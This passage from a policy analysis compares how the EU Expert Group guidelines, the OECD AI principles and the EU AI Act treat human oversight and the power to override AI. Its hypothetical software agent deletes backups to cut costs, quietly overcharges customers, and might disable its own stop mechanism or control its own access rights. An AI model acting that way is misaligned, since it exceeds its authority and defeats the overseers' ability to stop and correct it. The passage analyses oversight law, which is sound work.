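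But the phrase did not reach the guidelines. The draft's remark about people who delegate "decisions and actions" to machines may echo the ethics group's statement, which uses the same words. However, the remark describes a habit of consumers rather than a choice that people should keep. The AI4People survey covered topics from privacy to justice, so its use does not show that anyone borrowed principle 16 specifically. Tallinn's membership does not show that he influenced the oversight requirement either, since he was one of 52 members and the group cut the passage closest to his institute's main concern.

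Other sources explain the contents of the requirement better. The part on human agency relies directly on Article 22, a provision of European law that predates the Asilomar conference. The vocabulary of loops is also older than the conference. Engineers had long described a person who takes part in a control system as being "in the loop", and the debate on autonomous weapons had added the phrase "on the loop". The draft's levels of autonomy, fallback plans and fail-safe shutdown also come from engineering.

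Human-in-command, which seems the most likely of the terms to have been borrowed from Asilomar, has a nearer source in the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other civil society groups. Catelijne Muller, who wrote the EESC's opinion on AI, said in its *Artificial Intelligence* that humans should be in command of "if, when and how" people use AI in daily life. In a longer version of the quotation, in Eurasia Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, she also included what tasks people transfer to AI.

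Muller later joined the Expert Group. According to EU Reporter, she thought the Commission had fully taken up the requests in the committee's opinion by deciding to set up such a group. The EESC (2019) repeated its call for a human-in-command approach in January, between the draft and the final guidelines. The term then appeared in the final version. This does not prove that Muller or the committee put it there, but the link is much more direct than the one to Asilomar.

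The meaning of the term was not yet fixed. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller said in 2018 that humans should take high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions if a human was "in command", by which she meant able to explain the reasons for them. In case A, that would have required someone at the bank to understand the score. The Expert Group's definition does not include this condition, and the guidelines deal with explanations under transparency instead.

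The committee could itself have taken the idea from Asilomar. The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) dates the decision to prepare the opinion to September 2016, four months before the conference, and its adoption to May 2017, four months after. The opinion was therefore planned before the conference, but its wording may have been written afterwards. The opinion's "if, when and how" is close to Asilomar's "how and whether", though anyone who wants people to keep the choice of using a tool might well use similar words.

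The draft's passage on self-improving AGI is closer to the Asilomar list than anything in the oversight requirement is, because it combines the concerns about value alignment in Asilomar principle 10 and self-improvement in principle 22. But Klöver and Fanta name only Metzinger, not Tallinn, as having raised these dangers in the draft.

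## Human determination and the power to override in the OECD principles

Governments adopted the OECD Recommendation on AI six weeks after the Expert Group presented its final guidelines. The Recommendation called the role people should keep a "capacity for human determination", but did not define the term. In 2024, governments replaced it with the Expert Group's phrase, "human agency and oversight", and added a separate provision on overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems. The OECD gave concern about losing control as the reason for the new provision, but not for the one on human oversight.

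### The two texts side by side

Principle 1.2 in the OECD's 2019 text begins by listing values that include freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, fairness and labour rights. To protect them, "AI actors" should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art. AI actors are those with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including organisations that deploy or operate it. The bank in case A (the refused loan) and the company that runs the software agent in case B are both AI actors. The loan applicant is only a stakeholder, a wider category that includes everyone a system affects. She therefore gains no right of her own from the principle, although the bank should put safeguards in place.

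The words "such as" also make human determination only one example of a safeguard. A bank that used other safeguards instead could argue that it had followed the principle.

The OECD's current text differs from the original in several places that bear on human control:

| Provision | 2019 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of principle 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
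| Human role in principle 1.2 | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks named beside it | None | Use outside the intended purpose, intentional misuse, unintentional misuse |
| Stopping a system | A remark that an organisation may retire a system while it is running | The same remark, and mechanisms under principle 1.4 to override, repair or decommission a system safely |
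| Challenging a result, principle 1.3 | On the basis of plain information about the factors and logic | Plain information "where feasible and useful", and information that makes a challenge possible |
| Objectives in the definition of an AI system | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" (changed in 2023) |

The change to the definition removed the wording closest to Asilomar principle 16, which refers to "human-chosen objectives". The resemblance was limited, because the Asilomar participants said that people should choose the objectives, while the OECD assumed that they do. The newer definition allows for objectives that nobody has stated. The agent in case B, for example, might learn from its engineers' ratings that quick repairs earn approval, and then favour them over lasting ones. The old definition would probably have covered this agent too, since the company gave it goals, but it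 did not indicate that a system may also work towards other goals.

Governments also changed "autonomy" in principle 1.2 to "autonomy of individuals". This makes clear that the principle protects people's autonomy, since the definition also refers to the autonomy of AI systems.

### What "human determination" could mean

A determination can be a decision that settles a case, as when an office determines whether someone qualifies for a benefit. On this reading, the bank in case A needs somebody who can decide the loan application. This is close to the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, although principle 1.2 applies whether or not the original decision was fully automated. The reading is of little use in case B, where few of the agent's steps settle anyone's case.

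The phrase could also mean self-determination, people's ability to run their own lives. Its position supports this, because it directly follows a list of values that includes freedom, dignity and autonomy. On this reading, the bank might have to tell the applicant about the scoring before she applies and let her choose a human assessor instead. But it is odd to call self-determination a safeguard that a bank should "implement", because it is closer to the value that the safeguard protects.

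A third possibility is that people should determine whether to use AI at all. Of the three readings, this would be the closest to Asilomar's "how and whether". It would also be the most useful in case B, because it would apply to the company's decision to let an agent manage access rights. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), which builds on the work of the same expert group, offers slight support for this reading. It suggests that human rights analysis can identify high-risk situations in which more care is needed or AI "could be deemed unfit for use". However, that passage does not use the phrase "human determination", so it shows only that the OECD had considered the option of refusing AI.

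The best evidence of what governments meant in 2019 is an explanatory page where the OECD printed that year's wording with its reasons for the principle and described the safeguard as a "capacity for human intervention and oversight". This phrase fits a person stepping in while a system is in use, or reviewing its results, much better than it fits the choice to use AI. If this is what governments meant, the new wording of 2024 was largely a clarification. The OECD also calls for "values-alignment" on the page, but by this it meant designing systems with appropriate safeguards, which is less than Asilomar principle 10, on value alignment, requires.

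The vague phrase may have made agreement easier among the 42 countries that adopted the text, but it seems to have had little effect of its own. In an April report to its Council, the OECD (2024) listed what governments had done about principle 1.2. Its examples concern bias, privacy, quality labels, human rights assessments and draft legislation, and none is specifically about human determination. Governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such broad principles into practical measures.

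### Where the phrase may have come from

Seven months before the OECD adopted its text, a coalition of civil society groups and experts published a "Right to Human Determination" in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Public Voice is a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington. Rotenberg (2018), who then led EPIC, quoted the right in a submission to the US government: "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person."

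According to an explanatory memorandum, the right does not require a human decision before every action of a self-driving car, which would be impossible. In such cases, it means that a human assesses the outcome when the system fails. The right is meant to keep people, not machines, responsible for automated decisions. This is clearly the individual-case reading, since the right belongs to the person whom the decision concerns.

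There is good reason to suspect that the OECD's phrase came from the Universal Guidelines. The OECD lists Rotenberg as a civil society representative in its expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. During that period, Rotenberg presented the Guidelines at another OECD meeting in Paris, in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation* (2018). When governments adopted the Recommendation, EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) claimed a key role for civil society and the Public Voice in its development.

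None of this proves the connection. EPIC had an interest in claiming influence, and Rotenberg did not mention human determination in the Paris speech. The wording may also have changed after the expert group finished. The Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, says in *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) that the OECD reviewed and developed the group's proposals. According to its summary, the group's account of its deliberations, published by the OECD as *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, concentrates on defining an AI system and the stages of its lifecycle.

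If governments did borrow the phrase, they weakened it considerably. They turned a right of every individual into a capacity that organisations should have, and a final decision by a person into an example of a suitable safeguard. The provision of the Universal Guidelines that dealt most directly with loss of control was the "Termination Obligation", which requires an institution to shut down a system that it can no longer keep under human control. Rotenberg mentioned this obligation in Paris, but the 2019 Recommendation contains nothing like it.

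No known document links "human determination" to the Asilomar principles. The Public Voice lists them among its twenty references, but that list also includes the GDPR, the OECD's own privacy guidelines and several books, so it does not show where a particular provision came from. The OECD's expert group included people from OpenAI, DeepMind and the engineering association IEEE, but its membership list names nobody from the Future of Life Institute. The content also suggests a source other than Asilomar, because a right to have a person decide one's case resembles data protection law, in which EPIC specialised, far more than a choice about delegation.

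Influence from the EU is easier to imagine, since two European Commission officials belonged to the OECD's group. But the responsible OECD committee approved the draft Recommendation in mid-March 2019, more than three weeks before the EU's Expert Group presented its final guidelines. This may be why the two bodies first used different terms.

On 9 June 2019, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, issued a statement with an annex of AI principles. Two copies of the annex, including the one in The World and Japan Database (2019), repeat the OECD's phrase "capacity for human determination". G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month. The G20 includes China and India, neither of which had joined the OECD Recommendation. The OECD's 2024 revision did not change the G20 statement, which still contains the older phrase.

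### Why oversight and override ended up apart

The OECD's April 2024 report gives different reasons for the two changes. For principle 1.2, the concern was that people might use adaptable systems for tasks the systems were not designed for. Malicious users might also exploit them, for instance for cyberattacks or disinformation, and others might misuse them by mistake. The report proposed human agency and oversight as a safeguard against these risks.

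The OECD linked its revision of principle 1.4 to discussions about "humans losing control over AI systems". This was a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the OECD expected the discussions to continue at summits in Korea and France. It therefore suggested mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. Digital Policy Alert, which compared the old and new texts, counts this as one of three new provisions, along with two on misinformation and the integrity of information.

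In the OECD principles, human oversight mainly deals with what people might do with a system, while the power to override deals with what the system itself might do. The Expert Group had covered the two together, putting its question about a stop button in the part on oversight.

The separation has practical effects. Principle 1.2 ties oversight to human rights and democratic values, which suits a person with a serious grievance. But *Artificial Intelligence in Society* noted that human rights work better for substantial harms to a few people than for lesser harms to many. Human rights also primarily bind states, although private companies develop and run much of the AI in use. Principle 1.4 avoids both limits because it calls for action when a system behaves in undesired ways, whether or not that behaviour affects anyone's rights.

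Principle 1.4, on safety, is less clear about who should act. Under principle 1.2, AI actors should provide the safeguards, whereas principle 1.4 says only that mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate". It does not require a person to operate them. An OECD background note says the aim is to ensure that AI systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned safely "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words. A bank or other company could therefore rely on a second program to cut off the system automatically. That might work better than a person when seconds matter, but people would still depend on one machine to control another.

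Other parts of the Recommendation reduce the gap. The Recommendation describes its principles as complementary and says they should be considered as a whole. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for following all the others, according to their roles. In 2024 governments moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because the OECD had concluded that it matters for every principle and every phase of a system's life. A company therefore could not reasonably claim that good oversight under principle 1.2 excused it from needing a way to stop its system.

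### The loan applicant and the software agent

Under the current principle 1.2, the bank in case A should have people who can oversee its scoring system, and the addition on intended purpose gives them something definite to look for. If a supplier designed the score for small consumer loans, using it for mortgages would go beyond its intended purpose. A loan officer who took a low score as a sign of fraud would be misusing it unintentionally. Someone who reviewed a single application might notice neither problem, because the score in the file would look the same as any other.

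The applicant may still have lost some protection. If human determination meant that a person could decide her case, the 2019 text protected her more clearly than oversight does, since oversight may consist of analysts who study overall results. She can still challenge the refusal under principle 1.3. In 2019 the bank was supposed to give her plain information about the factors and the logic so that she could do this, but now it should explain them only where this is feasible and useful, and a bank with a very complex model might say that this condition is not met.

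The power to override helps the bank's customers as a group more than it helps the refused applicant. If the system began refusing almost everyone from one district, the bank could switch to human assessment, have the model corrected, or withdraw it. One mistaken refusal would hardly justify such steps. The provision also refers to overriding systems rather than reversing individual decisions, although a generous reading could include both.

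In case B, the misuse provision covers an attacker who takes over the agent to steal customer data. It also covers gradual extension of the agent's work, for example if a company that installed it to run servers later lets it approve staff expenses. This gives some protection against passive loss of control. However, a company could keep such an extension from counting as misuse by describing the intended purpose very broadly from the start, and the company in case B gave its agent broad authority.

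If the agent deletes backups to cut costs, it is doing the job the company gave it in a way nobody wanted, which is not misuse. Principle 1.4 is much more useful here, because under it the company should be able to stop undesired behaviour before anyone suffers harm. The other condition, a risk of undue harm, matters when the company is content with what the agent does, as it may be when an agent quietly overcharges customers.

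The provision requires mechanisms that "ensure" a system can be overridden, so the company would need a stop mechanism that the agent cannot disable. The Recommendation does not specify how to build one, and whether it would work on a more capable system is a technical question.

The word "safely" adds a further condition. To decommission the agent safely, the company would need engineers or another system that could take over. On this reading, the provision also limits dependence on AI, although the OECD did not present it as a remedy for dependence, and the provision does not require anyone to test the arrangement.

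Principle 1.4 does not address the earlier question of whether the company should have given the agent so much authority. If the Recommendation addresses this anywhere, it is in the accountability principle, under which AI actors should manage risks in every phase of a system's life, including planning and design. A careful company that assessed those risks could conclude that it should not use the agent. But this is a general duty to manage risk, and it differs from the Asilomar statement that people should choose whether to delegate.

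### Tangible risks, hypothetical scenarios and loss of control

The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post on the 2024 update, presents the principles as a response to "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations. It says the OECD deals with hypothetical scenarios in other ways, such as looking ahead to what is likely in the medium term. The aim was to keep the principles relevant to current problems and practical enough to act on. A disclaimer says the post gives its authors' opinions, which may differ from the OECD's official views.

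This account does not fit well with the official report, which had explained the override provision by the risk of losing control. The two are easier to reconcile if the provision is considered separately from that worry, since a way to stop a faulty system is useful even to someone who thinks that no AI will ever resist its operators. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, which explains the principle, is similarly practical and defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. The Recommendation itself never mentions loss of control, so governments could accept the provision without first agreeing on how likely such a loss was.

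Replies to a questionnaire that the OECD sent to delegates in December 2023 suggest that few governments were pressing for action on loss of control. When asked to choose the main risks of advanced AI from a prepared list, most respondents selected cybersecurity threats and disinformation, and many also chose bias and risks to safety. However, the OECD's chart of these answers covers only seven respondents, so it provides little information about the other delegates' views. Respondents did rank the alignment of AI objectives with human values among the important policy priorities, after governance, responsible use and people's safety. One government thought that more work might be needed to determine whether the principles were effective against the risks of the most advanced systems. The idea of an override provision seems to have come more from the debate at the safety summit than from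 these replies.

The Recommendation instructs the responsible committee to report again within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. This is slow for a provision whose value depends on what AI systems can do. Governments can act sooner, as they did in 2023, when they changed the definition of an AI system without waiting for the five-year report.

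## Human oversight as a legal duty in the EU AI Act

By 2024, when governments added the power to override AI systems to the OECD principles, the EU had spent four years turning the Expert Group's requirement of human oversight into law. The duty is binding, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, and much of it falls on the companies that make them.

### From the White Paper to the final text

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper for public comment, repeated almost word for word the Expert Group's statement that oversight helps to keep AI systems from undermining human autonomy. The Commission wanted to require oversight for high-risk applications, in a form that suited each use, and gave four examples:

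- A person checks and approves the system's output before it takes effect. For instance, only a human might reject an application for social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the running system and can step in or switch it off. A driverless car might have a stop button for this.
- The designers build in limits, so that the car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

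The refused credit card is almost the same as case A, the refused loan. If the credit card example had become a rule, the applicant could have asked for a human review under the AI legislation itself. Built-in limits would have helped most in case B, the software agent, because they work even when nobody is watching.

In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission replaced these options with a list of things that overseers must be able to do. It kept the requirement for human approval before an output takes effect only for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. It dropped human review after a refusal from the oversight requirement, so applicants would have to rely on the GDPR for such a review.

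The Parliament and the Council kept this structure but changed some details. The proposal required overseers to be able to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do, while the final text requires them to be able to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. This standard is lower but more realistic, since even developers do not fully understand large AI models. The negotiators also required that a stopped system end up in a safe state and that organisations using a system assign competent people to oversee it. They added a right to an explanation, for which the consumer organisation BEUC had campaigned, according to its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

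The introductory recitals of the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), refer to the Expert Group's guidelines and their seven requirements but do not mention the Asilomar principles.

### What Article 14 requires of a system

The Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In case A, a software firm might be the provider and the bank the deployer. A bank that built its own scoring system would be both.

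The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended law, sets out the oversight duty in five paragraphs. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The article therefore covers control during use, but not the earlier choice to delegate or a later complaint.

Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters especially where such risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, for example on data quality and accuracy. Loss of control is not a named risk, though it would count if it endangered people or their rights. An agent that ruined its owner's servers but harmed nobody else would be a marginal case at best.

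Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system might hold back every refusal until an employee has opened the file, or the provider's instructions might tell the bank to re-examine a sample of refusals each week. In both cases the provider chooses the measures, although it may not know how the bank's lending department works.

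The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. In case A, the loan officer should know, for example, that the score is less reliable for people with short credit histories, and she should not mistake a low score for evidence of fraud.

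Article 14 names automation bias, about three decades after the Commission warned that people might trust a computer's result too much. But it requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency. A loan officer who knows about automation bias may still approve the system's hundredth refusal of the day without opening the file.

Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. The Expert Group used the same phrase when it defined human-in-command, which suggests that part of this model was carried into the law. The power is narrower in Article 14, which gives it to whoever oversees the system, one situation at a time, and does not mention wider effects on society. The option not to use the system is the closest the article comes to the Asilomar idea that people choose whether to delegate.

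Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The bank could meet this requirement by returning to manual assessment. For the agent in case B, a safe halt might mean completing or reversing a half-installed update before shutting down.

One of the Act's recitals is more relevant to a system that resists correction. It states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its operator. An agent that controlled its own access rights would fail this test. But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties of their own, and the article itself does not mention a system that interferes with its stop button.

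Article 14 generally requires only that people be able to do these things. A bank could therefore use a system that complies with the article to refuse loans automatically, but the bank would still need a legal ground under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Two people for a biometric match

As an exception, a deployer of remote biometric identification may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras identified a visitor as someone the club had banned, two employees would each have to compare the images before the stewards removed him.

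The recitals justify the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. They allow one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggest that automatically logging both checks could be enough. The word "separately" matters because an employee who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Officers following a suspect through a crowd may have no time for two checks, but that reason hardly applies to an asylum file, where a wrong match could deprive somebody of the right to stay. The exception could thus remove the Act's strictest oversight rule in the areas where mistakes do the most harm.

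When police search recorded footage, the deployer rules in the European Commission's *Article 26* still prohibit them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. Like Article 22, this rule bars sole reliance on a machine, but it does not require a second person.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement resembles the data protection authorities' test for meaningful human involvement. If an organisation gives its reviewer no real authority, however, its decision is solely automated under the GDPR and may still be lawful, whereas the lack of authority is itself a breach of the AI Act.

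Deployers can decide how to use their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's measures. The Act sets no minimum time per file and no limit on how many systems one person may watch. A bank could train a capable employee well and then give her 400 files a day. The word "support" could be read to forbid this, but no court has yet interpreted it.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Companies that breach the provider or deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

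The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, weakened a more general duty on staff competence in July 2026. Until then, every provider and deployer of AI had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that its staff knew enough about it. Now they need only take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The legislators had concluded that a strict duty burdened small companies in particular. The change affects the company in case B, which must train its engineers under this general rule even if its agent is not high-risk.

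### Who now decides whether to delegate

For some uses, the legislators made the choice themselves by banning them in Article 5. The banned practices include AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, emotion recognition at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Metzinger and Bergmann failed to get their red lines into the Expert Group's guidelines, but the Act's ban on social scoring is effectively a red line.

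One of the bans is about delegation. Nobody may use AI to predict, based solely on a profile or an assessment of personality, whether a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The French law of 1978 made a similar distinction.

Most of the other bans concern harmful practices and have little to do with who decides. The same is true of the ban that legislators added in July 2026, which has applied since 2 December and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. No ban covers a delegation to AI merely because it cannot be reversed.

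Outside the banned uses, the Act lets deployers decide whether to use an AI system. The bank in case A must meet conditions before it uses a scoring system, but it does not have to show that a machine should assess borrowers or that a human assessment would be worse. The closest requirement to such a justification is the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, public bodies, private companies that provide public services and users of credit-scoring systems must complete one before first use. They must describe the intended use, the people it affects, the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. After completing the assessment, a bank may decide against the system, but the Act does not specify when it should.

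Even after a bank has chosen to use an AI system, it must suspend the system if it poses a risk, so the bank must be able to manage without it. This duty gives the bank a reason to keep people who can judge an application, although the Act does not explicitly require a fallback.

Principle 16 of the Asilomar list left the decision of whether and how to delegate to AI to unspecified "humans". The Act divides that decision among legislators, who exclude some uses, deployers, who choose among the remaining uses, and overseers, who can decide not to follow the system in a particular case. The person affected has no part in the decision but gains some rights to information.

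### The refused loan under the Act

Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, according to the rule as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. A credit score is a profile of the applicant, so the bank's system is high-risk.

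The bank cannot avoid this by having an employee make the final decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not change its classification. The AI Act therefore also covers refusals that fall outside Article 22 because a competent reviewer took part.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the provider must build or specify oversight measures, and the bank must assign oversight to competent staff with the authority to override the score. The bank must also tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system, even if the system only assists a human decision. Unlike other companies, a bank fulfils its duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so banking supervisors will influence what monitoring means in practice.

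After the refusal, the applicant may be able to use the right to an explanation set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies to a decision based on the output of most listed high-risk systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank might have to tell her, for example, that its officer relied mainly on the score, which two late payments had lowered.

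The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. If the bank refuses her automatically, the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a competent employee considers the score and then refuses her, Article 86 provides that right instead. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but probably too pessimistic for the many decisions in which an employee takes part.

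BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to let consumers challenge decisions effectively. But the article gives them no right to a new decision, so it does not help an applicant who wants a second review after a competent employee has refused her.

### When the software agent would count as high-risk

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The authority that the company in case B gives its agent does not determine the classification, so an agent with every password can fall outside the high-risk category. A simple program that sorts job applications falls within it because of its purpose.

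The Act's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The recitals give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and they exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity.

The July 2026 amendment narrowed this route. The European Parliament and Council explain that, under the new definition, the provider must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that serve only to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate work do not qualify. The agent's instructions in case B, to keep the service running and cut costs, fit these exclusions almost exactly. The oversight duty might therefore not apply even to an agent that ran the software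 of a large cloud provider.

The agent could also become high-risk through its effect on workers. The list includes systems intended to assign tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or to evaluate their performance. If the agent ranked the engineers by how many faults their updates caused and assigned work accordingly, Article 14 would probably apply. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud would not normally make the agent high-risk, though the GDPR's rule on automated decisions might apply.

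A less obvious route to high-risk classification depends on how the provider markets the agent. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promoted it.

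Suppose the developer advertises the agent for any office task, from running servers to selecting job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the agent would be high-risk, and the developer would have to design it for effective oversight. The company in case B would benefit from a proper stop mechanism because the same product can select job applicants. If the developer sold a specialised agent for running servers, with equally broad access, the company could not demand a stop mechanism under Article 14. The draft rule may cover many general agents, but for reasons that have little to do with the damage this agent could do to the company's systems.

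A company that puts an agent to a new use may also take on a provider's duties. If the company in case B began using a server agent to rank job applicants, the change of purpose could make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

Providers cannot avoid the category simply by dividing an agent into parts. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft treats complex and agentic systems as a whole. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, adds that the exemptions for low-risk tasks do not apply where the combined outputs materially influence an individual decision. That condition again concerns decisions about particular people, which are a small part of the agent's work.

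The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones, but only in areas already on the list. Running a company's software is not one of these areas, so the Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to bring the agent under Article 14 on that basis alone. The separate rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer of the model behind the agent whether or not the agent is classified as high-risk.

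### Dates, standards and guidance in late 2026

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. That was six days before Article 14 was due to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring. The duty will now apply to those uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

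Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully markets a high-risk system or puts it into service before the relevant cut-off date, other units of the same type and model can stay on the market without new obligations unless the design changes significantly. The bank in case A could therefore install a scoring system in time and keep using it under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, but those used by banks have none. This exception gives companies a reason to keep an old design unchanged even if better oversight tools become available.

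It is unclear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. The legislators postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter that has generally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right covers "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes credit scoring high-risk is among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 requires only that the system be on the list of high-risk uses.

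Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write the standards on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. In October 2026 they published the first standard, on quality management, while the rest remained in development.

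The standard on oversight has reached the draft stage. The German standards body DIN released an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took public comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. It divides oversight measures into later review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These categories resemble the White Paper's options more than the Expert Group's three loops.

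Several of the draft's headings address problems that Article 14 leaves open, including the time available to react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The last of these would matter for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day. The draft also covers the independence of people who check biometric matches. A separate international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026, but only harmonised standards create the legal presumption.

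The standards will shape what the duty means in practice, so it matters who writes them. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request concerns AI standards in general, but it is especially relevant to oversight, because deciding how long a person needs to question a machine is partly a political decision about cost and risk, even if it appears in a technical document.

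The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It has promised separate guidelines on the requirements those systems must meet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, reported no formal timetable for adopting the draft. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

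### Disputes over responsibility and effectiveness

Since the Act was proposed in 2021, legal scholars have questioned how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. The provider decides which oversight measures are necessary, but automation bias also depends on factors only the deployer controls: workload, targets and how managers react when an employee overrides the system. For example, if a bank rewards speed, its employees may ignore even a well-designed on-screen warning.

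The final text partly addresses this criticism by requiring deployers to appoint competent people and support them. Giving providers the larger role also makes sense, because a small bank cannot redesign a scoring system it has bought, and training cannot help its employees see which facts lowered a score if the system offers no way to see them. The weakness is that the provider can claim that the bank ignored its instructions, while the bank can claim that the instructions were unrealistic. Logs of how long employees spent on each file would help settle such a dispute, but Article 14 does not specifically require them.

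It is harder to establish whether oversight is "effective". The Act does not define the word, so Manheim and Homewood's warning that oversight requirements may codify vague ideas applies here. Effective oversight could mean that overseers catch most of the system's mistakes, that the decisions are better than the system would make alone, or only that overseers could intervene if they wished. A bank might satisfy the last and weakest reading by providing an override button, even if nobody had used it for a year.

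For credit scoring, the provider usually judges this itself, in an internal assessment that the Act requires before the system goes on the market. Market surveillance authorities can investigate later and order corrections, but they need some measure of effectiveness to show that a provider's assessment was wrong. A defender of this arrangement could say that outside certification of every listed system would be slow and that fines give providers a reason to be honest.

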